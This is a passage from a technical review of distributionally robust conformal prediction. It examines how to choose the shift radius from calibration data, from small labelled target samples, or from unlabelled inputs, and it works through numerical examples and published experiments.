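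Chance variation usually pushes the threshold up instead. Even if the model performs equally well everywhere, some slab in the sample will contain unusually many high scores, and the search raises the threshold to cover it. A slab of 100 cases with a true coverage of 90% will fairly often have an observed coverage of 87% or less, and the search picks the worst of many such slabs. A positive ρ̂ therefore does not prove that the population contains a harder group.

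### Algorithm 2: looking for one bad direction

Algorithm 2 replaces the random directions with one estimated from the data. It splits the calibration data in two and fits a linear regression of the scores on the inputs in the first half. The fitted coefficients form a direction v̂ along which the scores tend to rise. The algorithm then uses the second half to find the smallest threshold at which the worst coverage along v̂ is at least 1−α, and converts that threshold into ρ̂ as before.

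The regression takes on the order of n·d·min(n,d) steps, compared with k·n·d for sampling. With 5,000 cases (n), ten input variables (d) and 5,000 directions (k), that is about half a million steps instead of 250 million. Sampling takes fewer steps only if k is smaller than both n and d.

Algorithm 2 is easiest to justify when noise grows in one direction. Cauchois and colleagues describe a regression in which the label equals a mean plus normal noise whose size never decreases along a fixed direction v*. Ordinary conformal prediction gives every interval the same width, so it covers too few of the cases far along v*. A shift towards those cases lowers overall coverage, even though the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed.

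Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the score is the absolute error of a model that knows the true mean. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, except in the third of the population furthest along v*, where it is 2. The table shows each procedure's results at α = 0.1 and δ = 1/3 with unlimited data. Algorithm 1 uses slabs with uniformly drawn directions and α_v = 0.05, and Algorithm 2 uses half-spaces.

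| Procedure | Threshold | Coverage in the noisy third | Radius (halved chi-square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 2.28 | 75% | 0 |
| Algorithm 1, 1,000 input variables | 2.33 | 76% | 0.0002 |
| Algorithm 1, 10 input variables | 2.79 | 84% | 0.016 |
| Algorithm 2 | 3.29 | 90% | 0.066 |

Algorithm 1 does poorly here because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to any given direction. With ten input variables, 95% of directions have a cosine with v* of at most 0.60 in absolute value. Along a direction at that limit, 60% of the cases in the top third are noisy, so the search detects part of the problem. With 1,000 variables, the limit is 0.062 and only 36% of the cases in the top third are noisy, so the search detects almost nothing. In both cases the algorithm achieves the good coverage it guarantees in 95% of directions, but v* is among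 the other 5%.

The example also shows that ρ̂ depends on the target coverage, not just on the population. If the analyst asks for 95% coverage instead of 90%, Algorithm 2 returns 0.034 instead of 0.066, although the noisy third and the likely shift are the same. An analyst who then reused 0.034 with a 90% target would cover only 87% of the noisy third.

### The assumption behind Theorem 3

Theorem 3 gives conditions under which Algorithm 2 works for all directions at once, not just for v̂. As the sample grows, the worst coverage over all half-spaces of mass at least δ approaches a value no lower than 1−α, and exactly 1−α if the scores are distinct. The proof assumes that the distributions are continuous and that the score function and estimated direction converge to fixed limits. Its most demanding assumption is that a single direction v* is the worst at every threshold.

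That assumption has two parts. First, as the cut-off moves further along v*, the chance that a case beyond it exceeds any given score must never fall. Second, no half-space in another direction with at least the same mass may have higher scores, again judged by the chance of exceeding any given score. Regression with noise that grows along one direction satisfies both parts if the inputs are standard normal and the score is the absolute or squared error around the true mean.

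Linear regression can recover v* only if the inputs are also rotationally symmetric after a linear rescaling and the scores have some linear relation to the inputs. That linear relation is missing when the model errs more at both extremes of vᵀx, perhaps because it saw few training cases there. If the inputs are symmetric, the large errors at the two extremes cancel in the regression, and v̂ is little more than sampling noise. Sampling directions would still detect the high scores in the outer slabs if one of the directions happened to lie close to v.

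Cauchois and colleagues call these assumptions strong and acknowledge that they conflict with the distribution-free aims of conformal prediction. They recommend the procedure even where the assumptions fail, because they consider it worthwhile in itself to look for variation in coverage within a dataset. That is a fair reason to run the search, but it doesn't make the result a bound on ρ*.

### The experiments

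The experiments appeared in versions of the paper from 2020 to 2024. In the synthetic experiment, the label was a linear function of ten standard normal inputs plus standard normal noise. The score was the squared error of a linear model, which the experimenters gradually changed from correct to completely wrong. The target population had the same relation between inputs and labels, but the mean of the first input was 2 instead of 0. Algorithm 1 set the radius for prediction sets with a coverage target of 95%, using 5,000 directions, δ = 1/3 and α_v = 0.05. The calibration and test samples had 5,000 cases each, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

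With the correct model, both methods reached 95% coverage, and the robust sets were only slightly larger. As the model got worse, coverage fell sharply for the ordinary sets but held for the robust sets over a fairly wide range of model errors.

The radius cannot have been large enough for the shift in the data. Moving the mean of one standard normal input by 2 produces a halved chi-square divergence of (e⁴−1)/2, about 27, while the ceiling for δ = 1/3 and α = 0.05 is 0.034. The robust sets maintained coverage because the scores shifted much less than the inputs. With the correct model, the scores did not shift at all, because each score was the square of the noise.

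The paper also reports that the ordinary sets had lower coverage than robust sets of the same size. This is impossible for a fixed model, because two intervals with the same centre and width are identical. The paper must therefore be comparing different models, with the ordinary method needing a worse model to produce intervals as wide as the robust ones.

Cauchois and colleagues ran a test on nine real regression datasets from the public UCI repository. They randomly split each dataset 50 times into equal parts for training, calibration and testing, and fitted a random forest. To simulate a shift, they gave the test cases weights that rose or fell exponentially along the direction in which the inputs vary most. The coverage of ordinary conformal sets was often below the 95% target, even when the weights varied only slightly.

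The robust sets in this test used a fixed radius of 0.01, roughly the median chi-square divergence between the original and the tilted data. This radius was chosen with knowledge of the shifts, so the experiment tested the robust threshold but not the procedures for estimating ρ. Average coverage rose above 95% on five datasets where the ordinary method had failed.

| Dataset | Reported chi-square divergence |
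|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.03 |
| Delta ailerons | 0.02 |
| Kinematics | 0.04 |
| Puma | 0.05 |
| Airfoil | 3.65 |

All five values exceed the radius, and airfoil's is 365 times as large. If the airfoil scores had shifted as much as the data, the theorem would guarantee only 53% coverage under the halved chi-square convention, or 63% without the halving. The paper links the results on the other four datasets to still higher divergences, although one of them, ailerons, kept its coverage. Given the success on airfoil, the size of the divergence cannot explain the pattern by itself. Whether the tilt moved cases towards high or low scores matters at least as much.

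The image experiments are the hardest test, because nobody designed the shifts to suit the method. Cauchois and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 70% of each original dataset and calibrated on the rest. The score was the negative log-probability of the label. The new populations were CIFAR-10.1 (2,000 images), an extended version of the MNIST handwritten digits (50,000), and ImageNetV2 (10,000). They estimated the radius with Algorithm 1, Algorithm 2, and a variant of Algorithm 2 that finds the direction by separating the higher half of the scores from the lower half with a linear classifier.

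The ordinary sets' coverage fell short by 7 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 10 on ImageNetV2, as mentioned above. It also fell short on the new digits, where the classifier's accuracy had dropped less. Over 20 random splits, all three ways of estimating the radius gave higher coverage than the ordinary method on every dataset. Their sets were not substantially larger, even on ImageNetV2, which has many classes.

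Cauchois and colleagues find the agreement among the three estimates notable, because the new test sets are unlikely to be half-spaces of the old ones. The results can also be read less favorably, because each procedure produces a single threshold, and any higher threshold raises coverage, however it was chosen. They show that the differences within these datasets were large enough to produce a helpful correction, but not that the procedures found the direction in which the images had changed.

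The ordinary coverages also give a lower bound on the true shift. The drop from 95% to 88% on CIFAR-10.1 requires a halved chi-square divergence of at least 0.07² / (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), or 0.052, and the drop on ImageNetV2 requires at least 0.056. At α = 0.05, a search over regions that hold a third of the data cannot return a radius above 0.034. To reach 0.052, δ would have to be below about 0.26. With a larger δ, the sets could still have covered 95% of the new images, but without a guarantee for a shift of that size.

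### From the calibration data to the next population

The sets from either algorithm have approximately 1−α coverage on large regions of the population that supplied the calibration data, along most sampled directions or along v̂. They also have this coverage on any other population whose scores lie within ρ̂ of the calibration scores, including populations with a conditional shift. The coverage is approximate in both cases because ρ̂ and the threshold come from the same sample.

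The second statement is less general than it sounds, because ρ̂ can be small. In the earlier example with the difficult third, ρ̂ was 0.026 and the overall miss rate was 5%. If all those misses fell in another third of the population, whose shape the search did not consider, coverage there would be 85%. A target population consisting only of that third lies outside the radius, although all its cases could have come from the calibration data.

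Nothing in the calibration data connects ρ̂ with ρ*. A new scanner, law or disease can change the scores in ways that no part of the old population resembles. The estimate also depends on how varied the calibration data are. Data from ten clinics contain differences for the search to find, whereas a large sample from a single clinic with uniform patients gives a ρ̂ close to zero and therefore a smaller safety margin, even though the next clinic may be just as different in both cases. Cauchois and colleagues call their way of estimating the shift "well-motivated, but still heuristic", and they name the right level of robustness as perhaps the most glaring open question.

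The estimate is more dependable as a lower limit. If the sample is large and the analyst named the regions in advance, a radius below ρ̂ gives too little coverage to a group within the analyst's own data. If that group could plausibly make up most of the future population, the radius should be at least ρ̂. The analyst still has to judge how much to add for changes that the data have never shown.

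Later applications have adopted the robust threshold more readily than the search for a radius. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* takes the radius as given, as do Rahaman and colleagues, while Aolaritei and colleagues tune theirs empirically.

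## Estimating the radius from a small labelled sample of the new population

Labelled cases from the target population provide direct evidence about the shift, which the calibration data alone do not. Suppose a user has m independent labelled target cases and computes their scores with the trained model. The user can then estimate the divergence between the distributions of the n source scores and the m target scores, and use the estimate as ρ. The scores are one-dimensional even if the inputs are images or patient records, so the comparison looks easy. The direction of the estimation error matters because only an estimate below ρ* puts coverage at risk.

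### Plug-in estimates

The simplest estimator is a histogram. The user divides the score range into B bins, computes the share of each list that falls in each bin, and puts the shares into the divergence formula. Two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions.

Binning can lower the estimate. A score's bin is a fixed function of the score, so the divergence between the binned distributions never exceeds the true one, by the data-processing inequality. In the earlier example of a clinic that loses the easier half of its patients, ρ* is 0.5 under the halved chi-square divergence. Two bins split at the source median give the full 0.5, but two bins split at the source's 95% quantile give only 0.026.

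Sampling noise biases the estimate upward, because two samples from the same population rarely have identical histograms. If nothing has shifted and the user knows the source shares exactly, the halved chi-square estimate averages (B−1)/(2m), and the KL estimate is similar. With 20 bins and 100 labels, that average is 0.095. At α = 0.1, a user who set the radius to this value would raise the level from 0.90 to 0.972 even though nothing has shifted. Under total variation, 20 equally likely bins give an average estimate of about 0.17, which exceeds α, so the prediction set would include every label. If even one target score falls into a bin with no source scores, the estimated KL and chi-square divergences are infinite.

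A kernel density estimate replaces the bins with a smooth curve, made by placing a small bell curve on every score and adding them up. If the bell curves have the same width for both samples, this is equivalent to adding the same kind of random noise to both distributions. Adding that noise cannot increase the divergence between them, so wide bell curves give estimates that are too low. Narrow ones pick up chance variation in each sample and give estimates that are too high. Without assumptions about how smooth the true densities are, the user cannot tell which error is larger.

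The user can also train a classifier to tell target cases from source cases in an equal mixture of the two. If the classifier gives a case probability p of coming from the target, the estimated likelihood ratio is p/(1−p), and the user averages f of these ratios over source cases to estimate the divergence. The estimate tends to be too low if the classifier misses a real difference or the user caps large ratios for stability. It tends to be too high if the user evaluates an overfitted classifier on its own training cases. For total variation, the classifier's accuracy on new cases is enough to give a lower bound, because no classifier can have an expected accuracy above (1 + total variation)/2. An accuracy of 60% therefore indicates a total variation of at least 0.2, apart from sampling error, and a better classifier might raise that bound.

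### Variational estimates and their direction

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2010), in *Estimating Divergence Functionals and the Likelihood Ratio by Convex Risk Minimization*, avoid estimating the two densities separately. Their method rests on a formula that expresses an f-divergence as the result of a search over functions T of the score:

D_f(P‖Q) = sup_T { E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)] }

Here f* is the convex conjugate of f, defined by f*(u) = sup_t {ut − f(t)}. For the halved chi-square divergence, f*(u) = u + u²/2 for u ≥ −1. The best T is the derivative of f at the likelihood ratio, so finding it also gives the ratio. In practice the user searches a limited family of functions, such as those a neural network can represent, and replaces the two expectations with sample averages.

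Suppose 10% of source scores and 17.5% of target scores lie above some threshold q. Let T be 0.75 above q and −0.083 below it. The first expectation is then 0.0625 and the second is 0.03125, so the divergence is at least their difference, 0.03125. The two-coin expression gives the same value for these two shares, and no two-valued function with a step at q gives a larger bound. If the score distributions also differ in other ways, the true divergence is larger.

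Every choice of T gives a lower bound on ρ*, and a radius below ρ* does not guarantee coverage. If the user evaluates T on the same cases used to find it, overfitting can push the estimate above the true value. Evaluating T on fresh cases removes that bias, but the quantity being estimated is still no larger than ρ*. The estimate can therefore show that a proposed radius is too small, but never that it is large enough.

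The estimate may still be large enough to ensure coverage on this target. If the family contains every two-valued function with a single step, the best value in the family is at least the sufficient radius. With unlimited data, the estimate would then lie between the sufficient radius and ρ*.

### Why no sample bounds the divergence from above

For KL and chi-square, adding a finite safety margin to an estimate cannot guarantee that the result is at least ρ* with 95% probability for every target distribution.

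Suppose a procedure uses m target scores to compute an upper bound on the divergence that holds in at least 95% of samples, whatever the target population. Take any target population and replace a small share γ of its cases with cases whose scores never occur in the source. The divergence is now infinite, so the procedure must return infinity in at least 95% of samples from the altered population. But such a sample contains a replaced case with probability at most mγ, and otherwise it is distributed like a sample from the original population. Since γ can be as small as we like, the procedure must also return infinity in at least 95% of samples from the original population. This holds even if the original target is identical to the source and the user knows the source distribution exactly.

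Requiring the target to stay within the source's range doesn't help. Suppose a fraction γ = 1/10,000 of target cases falls in a region of scores that has a probability of one in a billion under the source. These cases contribute about 5 to the halved chi-square divergence. A sample of 100 labelled target cases has a 99% chance of missing them, and they change coverage by at most 0.01 percentage points. So the part of the divergence that no sample can bound may be irrelevant to the prediction sets.

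In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove a related limit on lower bounds for mutual information, which is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Any distribution-free lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence can grow no faster than the logarithm of the sample size N.

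The KL divergence of a target from a source with N source scores shows why. Suppose a mixture takes a share 1/N from the target and the rest from the source. Unless N is very small, more than a third of samples of N scores from the mixture contain no target cases, so they look like source samples. But no score is more than N times as probable under the target as under the mixture, so the KL divergence from the mixture is at most ln N. A lower bound that must be valid for the mixture can therefore seldom exceed ln N for the original source either. With 999 scores, the limit is 6.9. The missing upper bound is a greater obstacle to choosing a radius than this limit, which hardly matters because a KL radius of 1 already requires more than half a million calibration cases at α = 0.1.

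An assumption can supply the radius. If no score is more than B times as probable in the target as in the source, the halved chi-square divergence is at most (B−1)/2 and the KL divergence is at most ln B. But the user then needs a reason to believe that the bound B holds.

Without assumptions, a finite sample cannot give an upper bound on total variation much below 1, its maximum. For example, the range of a continuous score can be divided into millions of narrow cells, with neighbouring cells grouped in pairs. If the target uses one randomly chosen cell from each pair, at double the source's density, the total variation distance is 0.5. But a sample of a few hundred target scores cannot be distinguished from a source sample unless two scores land in the same pair. If the target instead uses one cell in every hundred, at a hundred times the source's density, the distance is 0.99 and the difference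 is just as hard to detect.

### What a sample can bound

Coverage at a threshold depends only on the share of scores at or below it, so fine-scale changes in the distribution that leave these shares nearly unchanged have little effect on coverage. Let F₀(q) and F_test(q) be the shares of source and target scores at or below q, and let Δ be the largest value of F₀(q) − F_test(q) over all q. Target coverage is at least source coverage minus Δ at every threshold. The user can therefore treat Δ like a total variation radius and raise the level from 1−α to 1−α+Δ.

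This gap does have a distribution-free upper bound. By the two-sided form of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, the error of the target distribution function is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1−δ. At 95% confidence that is 0.136 for m = 100 and 0.043 for m = 1,000. At α = 0.1, a hundred labels therefore give the set of all labels even if the two samples agree perfectly. At least 185 labels are necessary before the level can fall below 1. (Only one direction of error matters here, and the one-sided version of the inequality lowers the requirement to 150.)

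With 1,000 labels and an observed gap Δ̂ of 0.03, the level is 0.90 + 0.03 + 0.043 = 0.973. The source sample has an error of its own, but it drops out if the user takes the threshold from the same calibration scores that entered the comparison. Writing F̂ for observed shares, the argument is

F_test(q) ≥ F̂_test(q) − 0.043 ≥ F̂₀(q) − Δ̂ − 0.043.

If the user later applies the radius to a fresh calibration sample, the source-side error comes back.

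The DKW bound is loose because it covers all thresholds at once. A user who fixes one threshold before looking at the target labels can use the binomial distribution instead. Suppose the user picks ρ = 0.026 under the halved chi-square divergence, which puts the threshold at the 950th smallest of 999 source scores. If 4 of 100 target cases score above it, the exact 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 8.9%, so coverage is at least 91.1% at that confidence level. The DKW lower bound on coverage from the same data is only 82.4%. The binomial check shows with 95% confidence that 0.026 is sufficient for this target population, but it does not bound ρ*.

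The check is strict. With five misses the limit is 10.2%, so the radius fails. Even if the true coverage is 95%, a sample of 100 passes only 44% of the time. The user can test several radii without correcting for multiple tests by fixing the list in advance, starting with the largest, and stopping at the first failure. The search can end with too low a threshold only if the highest inadequate threshold on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

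### Calibrating on the target labels directly

If the list of candidate radii is long and fine enough, the search stops at a threshold near the 96th smallest of the 100 target scores, which is the lowest threshold with at most four misses. The user could have found this threshold from the target sample without source data or a divergence. The DKW argument has the same weakness, because its first inequality already bounds target coverage using target scores alone, and the step through the source can only raise the threshold.

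The main objection to estimating a radius from labelled target data is that the same labels can calibrate a threshold directly, and the sufficient radius is only a conversion of that threshold. If the 91st of 100 target scores falls at the source's 95% quantile, the conversion gives ρ = 0.026, and using this radius gives the same threshold again, as it did for Algorithm 1. An estimate of the full divergence ρ* would give a higher threshold, or an invalid one if the estimate is too low.

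Direct calibration on the target also needs few labels: at α = 0.1, nine are enough for ordinary conformal prediction, with the largest of the nine scores as the threshold. Average coverage is then 90%, but coverage varies widely from one sample of nine to another. It follows a beta distribution whose 5th percentile is 0.05^(1/9), or about 0.72, so one user in twenty gets a threshold that covers less than 72% of the target population. With 100 labels, the 5th percentile is about 0.85.

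To get 90% coverage with 95% confidence, and not just on average, a user needs to choose a larger target score as the threshold. The table gives the threshold's position among the m target scores at α = 0.1.

| Target labels | 90% coverage on average | 95% confidence, binomial | 95% confidence, DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th | none | none |
| 30 | 28th | 30th | none |
| 100 | 91st | 96th | none |
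| 300 | 271st | 279th | 294th |
| 1,000 | 901st | 916th | 943rd |

The binomial method gives a finite threshold with 29 or more labels. *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which applies conformal prediction to decisions that must satisfy a constraint with high probability, uses a simpler formula. The formula adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the level, where m is the number of labels and 1−δ is the confidence, and needs 170 labels for a finite threshold in the same setting.

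Converting the binomial threshold into source units gives a distribution-free upper bound on the sufficient radius, which ρ* does not provide. If the 96th of 100 target scores falls at the source's 98% quantile, the bound is 0.163 under the halved chi-square divergence, compared with the estimate of 0.026 from the 91st score. The radius is that uncertain with 100 labels, even though the two thresholds are only five places apart.

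### How many labels an accurate threshold needs

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) show in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that there is a limit to how far cleverer use of the source data can reduce the number of target labels needed if the shift is unrestricted. They study classifiers with a separate threshold for each of K classes, and require the thresholds to be valid and within ε of the lowest valid ones. Validity alone needs no labels, because an infinite threshold is always valid.

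For small ε, there are two target distributions with the same source data and the same unlabelled inputs such that any procedure using fewer than a constant times 1/ε² target labels fails on at least one of them with probability 1/4 or more. Halving the error thus takes about four times as many labels. With K classes, the total number of labels grows in proportion to K log K/ε². The factor K is the number of thresholds, and the factor log K comes from requiring all of them to be accurate at once.

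The proof for many classes pairs the classes and gives each pair a hidden sign that determines which class has slightly higher scores. Accurate thresholds would reveal every sign, so the labels must contain enough information to identify all of them. The limit applies to any procedure that outputs thresholds, including one that first estimates a radius and then inflates a source quantile.

The matching method is the binomial threshold, with the 5% failure probability divided among the classes. For 60 classes, it needs at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total. On NTU-60, a dataset of recordings of 60 human actions, Han and colleagues calibrated on some people and tested on others. With 79 labels per class, the prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary conformal calibration on the same labels, and with 149 they were 2.25 times as large.

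Collecting the labels at random increases the number needed. In a simulation with 345 classes, each class needed 91 labels. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, drawing 345 × 91 cases at random still left 59% of the thresholds infinite on average.

The NTU-60 results also contain the best evidence against discarding the source data too early. With 19 target labels per class, ordinary calibration on the target covered 75.7% on average in the six worst classes, with 7.0 labels per set. Thresholds from the source alone did better, covering 79.3% with 4.6 labels per set. Target calibration overtook the source in coverage only at about 42 labels per class. One could not have predicted this from the source data, and after a change of sensor and dataset the source thresholds covered only about 50% of cases instead of 90%.

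### Using the labels to find where the model fails

Using a radius and calibrating directly both raise the threshold by the same amount for every case. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, use some of the labels to make the sets larger where the model is unreliable. They leave the old classifier unchanged and split the target labels in two. They train an audit model on one part to predict whether the classifier's answer for a given input is right. They then combine the audit model's output with the classifier's and calibrate the threshold on the other part. Because the calibration cases come from the target population, average coverage is at least 1−α without any radius, even if the audit model is poor.

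The experiments used between 200 and 5,000 target labels. In one, a tumour classifier trained on images from one hospital was tested on a mixture in which 10% of the images came from another. Every method that calibrated on the target, including ordinary conformal prediction, reached 90% coverage overall, but the ordinary sets had coverage well below 90% on the images where the classifier was least reliable. The audited sets came closer to 90% on those images and were about as small on average.

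One version of the method also guarantees coverage within the groups of reliable and unreliable cases. Coverage in a group can fall below 1−α by at most (1+α) times the share of all cases that the audit model assigns to the wrong group, divided by the group's share of the population. If the model misassigns 5% of cases and the group holds 20% of the population, the guarantee at α = 0.1 is only 62.5%. Zhou and colleagues name very small samples as the main weakness, since training the audit model leaves fewer labels for calibration.

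### Radii in runtime verification and planning

Engineers who use robust conformal prediction have mostly relied on plug-in estimates of the radius. The clearest example is runtime verification, where the score measures how far the monitor's prediction overstates the system's actual margin of safety.

Zhao and colleagues computed these scores for simulated trajectories from the source and the target, fitted a kernel density to each set, and integrated the difference between the two densities to estimate the total variation distance. They repeated this for three versions of the score and used the largest value as the radius. For a robot arm, 800 trajectories from each side gave radii of 0.051 and 0.076 in two experiments. For an F-16 aircraft, 1,000 from each side gave the 0.142 mentioned earlier. The promised coverage was 80%. On the aircraft, the direct version of the monitor reached that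 level only when it used the radius.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* follows the same procedure for a drone swarm whose reference speed drops from 6 to 5.9. With 800 source and 500 target trajectories, the estimated radius was 0.172 for a specification that concerns a single drone. For a specification that includes communication between drones, it was 0.140 with five drones, 0.077 with seven and 0.145 with ten. The robust sets again reached 80% coverage.

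None of these radii is certified to cover the true shift, because a kernel density estimate can overestimate or underestimate it and the estimates have no confidence margin. In the robot-arm and drone studies, the test trajectories also came from the same pool as those used for the estimate, so the coverage results are not an independent check. Both papers state that the estimate is meant to validate the algorithms and that the radius is a tuning parameter in practice. Estimating the radius this way would make little sense in deployment, because 500 target trajectories are enough to calibrate an 80% threshold directly, at the 401st smallest score.

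For the robot arm, the experiment's design gives a firmer bound on the shift than the sample does. The box it picks up starts at a random point in a square 0.2 wide, and in the target the square moves by 0.01 along both axes. The two squares share 0.95² = 90.25% of their area, so the total variation between the distributions of starting points is 0.0975. The same simulator turns starting points into trajectories in both the source and the target, so by the data-processing inequality the total variation between the score distributions is at most 0.0975. This argument ignores a filter that removes failed grasps. Both estimates are below 0.0975, as they should be. The KL and chi-square divergences between the distributions of starting points are infinite, since some of the target's starting points never occur in the source.

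In their optimisation study, Zhao and colleagues calculate the radius from known distributions instead of a sample. A robot has to reach a goal despite random disturbances, whose standard deviation rises from 0.01 to 0.013. A formula for Gaussian distributions gives a KL radius of 0.079. In 100 trials with one test case each, coverage was 80% without the radius and 96% with it, compared with the promised 90%.

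However, the radius looks too small for the shift in the data. The KL divergence of the target from the source is 0.083 for a single disturbance. The robot experiences four disturbances at each of five time steps, and if all 20 are independent, their total divergence is 1.65. A KL radius that large would require hundreds of millions of calibration cases. Coverage held because the score depends only on where the robot ends up, which shifts far less than the full list of disturbances.

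For motion planning among moving obstacles, Rahaman and colleagues state that the radius cannot be known without prior knowledge, and they offer two ways to estimate it. The first compares scores from a few target trajectories with synthetic scores from their generative model. The second uses a theorem to bound the 2-Wasserstein distance between the model's output and the true distribution from the model's error on a small validation set. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the root-mean-square distance by which cases must move to turn one distribution into the other. In simulation, both radii kept coverage at the guaranteed 90% in all ten test environments, five of which were not in the model's training data.

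Several steps weaken the guarantee that the theorem appears to give the second radius. One constant in the bound describes how steeply a neural network's output can change, and its estimate is the steepest change among randomly sampled pairs of points. A steeper pair may exist, so the estimate can be too low. The calculation also drops a term that disappears only as the number of steps in the generative model grows. Finally, the planner uses the radius for the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the largest distance any case has to move, which is never smaller than the 2-Wasserstein distance and can be much larger.

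### When a radius still helps

Direct calibration at α = 0.1 needs at least nine target labels. With only five, no finite threshold computed from the target alone guarantees 90% coverage, whereas a large source sample with an assumed radius still gives a usable prediction set. Five labels are too few to certify that radius, but they can provide evidence against it. If three of them score above the robust threshold, the user can reject the claim of 90% coverage, because the chance of three or more misses in five would then be below 1%. The NTU-60 results suggest that source data can remain useful with well over nine labels per class when the shift is moderate.

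A radius also helps if the population is likely to keep changing after the user has collected the labels, because direct calibration guarantees coverage only for the population that supplied the sample. The user can allow for later change by centring the ball on the target sample instead of the old calibration data. The radius then has to cover only the change since the labels were collected, not the whole distance from the source, though the user can't estimate the size of that change from the sample. With 100 target labels and a halved chi-square radius of 0.01 for future drift, the threshold moves from the 91st to the 95th smallest target score.

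Unlike a threshold, a bound on the shift in the data stays valid when the model changes, so one radius can serve many models. But the user can also rescore the labelled cases with any new model that did not train on them, which weakens the case for a shared radius. Covering 20 models at once with 1,000 labels raises the DKW error only from 0.043 to 0.058. A shared radius is more useful when the labels cannot be released, for instance when a hospital may publish a measure of how much its population has changed but not its patient records. That measure would have to be an upper bound on the divergence between high-dimensional data distributions, which no sample can provide without further assumptions.

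## What unlabelled inputs from the new population can and cannot show

A hospital has its new scans long before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. The scans show the covariate shift, but they contain no information about conditional shift, which the radius must also cover.

### Two targets with the same inputs

Suppose a classifier labels scans as healthy or ill and is right for 95% of source patients. Let the score be 0 for the label it predicts and 1 for the other label. At α = 0.1 the threshold is 0, so each prediction set contains only the predicted label, and the sets cover 95% of source patients.

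Two other hospitals, North and South, have scans with exactly the same distribution as the source. North diagnoses patients as the source did, so its scores have the same distribution too, and ρ* = 0. South has adopted a new definition of the disease, and its diagnoses contradict the classifier for 40% of patients. Coverage at South is 60%, and the halved chi-square divergence of its scores is

(0.60 − 0.95)² / (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 1.29.

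A procedure that uses only source data and unlabelled target scans cannot distinguish the two hospitals. If its estimate is at least 1.29 with 95% probability at South, the same is true at North, where zero would be enough. The divergence would be larger still, 9.5, at a hospital whose diagnoses always contradicted the classifier, so a procedure that is valid for every label rule must also return at least 9.5 at North. The user could have calculated that number without any target scans, and using it as the radius produces prediction sets that contain both labels. An estimator based on inputs alone therefore cannot certify a useful radius for the joint distribution of inputs and labels, however many inputs it uses.

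Unlike labelled target cases, unlabelled inputs cannot bound coverage either, since it is 95% at North and 60% at South.

For the KL divergence, a simple identity separates the known part from the unknown part:

KL(data) = KL(inputs) + average over target inputs of KL(labels given the input).

Unlabelled data identify only the first term on the right. That term is a lower bound on the shift in the data, but not on ρ*, because ρ* measures only the shift in the scores.

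### The radius that weighting leaves open

Ai and Ren correct for the covariate shift with estimated weights, so the user has to choose a radius only for the conditional shift. At South all the weights would equal 1, so the radius would have to cover the whole shift.

Their theorem requires the conditional divergence to be at most ρ at almost every input, but the guarantee also holds if the divergence is at most ρ on average over the target inputs. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the worst-case coverage g is convex in the radius and the level together.

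Errors in the weights lower the coverage guarantee further, by at most half the weights' average absolute error times the slope of g at the inflated level. At α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01 under the halved chi-square divergence, the slope is about 1.25, so an average error of 0.1 can lower guaranteed coverage by about 6 percentage points.

Ai and Ren suggest setting ρ from knowledge of the application or a small labelled target sample, or trying a range of values. All their experiments use a range. In the simulations, label noise beyond 1.86 standard deviations is 1.59 times as common in the target as in the source, which gives a conditional KL divergence of 0.01. They tried five radii from 0.005 to 0.025. Weighting alone gave less than the nominal 90% coverage, and adding ρ = 0.01 brought coverage almost exactly to 90%.

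This precision comes from the design of the simulation. 1.86 is the 93.7% quantile of the absolute noise in the source, and 0.937 is also the inflated level for a KL radius of 0.01. The simulated shift is therefore the worst one in the ball, and a less harmful shift of the same size would have led to overcoverage.

The simulations also show that the split reduces the number of calibration cases needed. A single radius for inputs and labels together has to include the KL divergence of the inputs, which is 0.64 in the strongest setting. With a total radius of 0.65, a finite interval at α = 0.1 would need about 17,000 calibration cases. Each run had 1,000, and the joint method often returned infinite intervals.

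The three applications with real data had a coverage target of 80%:

- **Education.** The task was to predict how students who did not receive a lesson on learning mindsets would have done with it, using data from students who did. The outcomes were partly simulated, and Ai and Ren created the conditional shift by removing two input variables. They tried radii from 0.001 to 0.04.
- **Income.** A model trained on census data from New York predicted whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000. The radii ran from 0.005 to 0.04.
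- **Misinformation.** Data from 811 participants in one study served to predict how willing 1,583 participants in a replication were to share news headlines. The radii were the same as for income.

In all three, ordinary and weighted sets covered less than 80%. The sets with an added ρ came close to the target for a wide range of radii, though radii from 0.005 to 0.04 only raise the level from about 0.84 to 0.90. Ai and Ren needed the target labels to see which values of ρ worked. A user with only inputs could compute the same prediction sets but couldn't tell which to choose.

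### Bounds from the scores of all possible labels

A classifier gives a score to every possible label, so even when the true label is unknown, its score must lie between the smallest and largest scores for that input. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses this range to bound the average coverage gap over all α from 0 to 1, where the gap is the absolute difference between source and target coverage.

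Let F↓(s) be the share of target inputs whose smallest score is at or below s, and F↑(s) the share whose largest score is. The unknown F_test(s) lies between them. With F₀ and p₀ for the distribution function and density of the source scores, the bound is

average gap ≤ ½ ∫ p₀(s) [ |F₀(s) − F↑(s)| + |F₀(s) − F↓(s)| + F↓(s) − F↑(s) ] ds.

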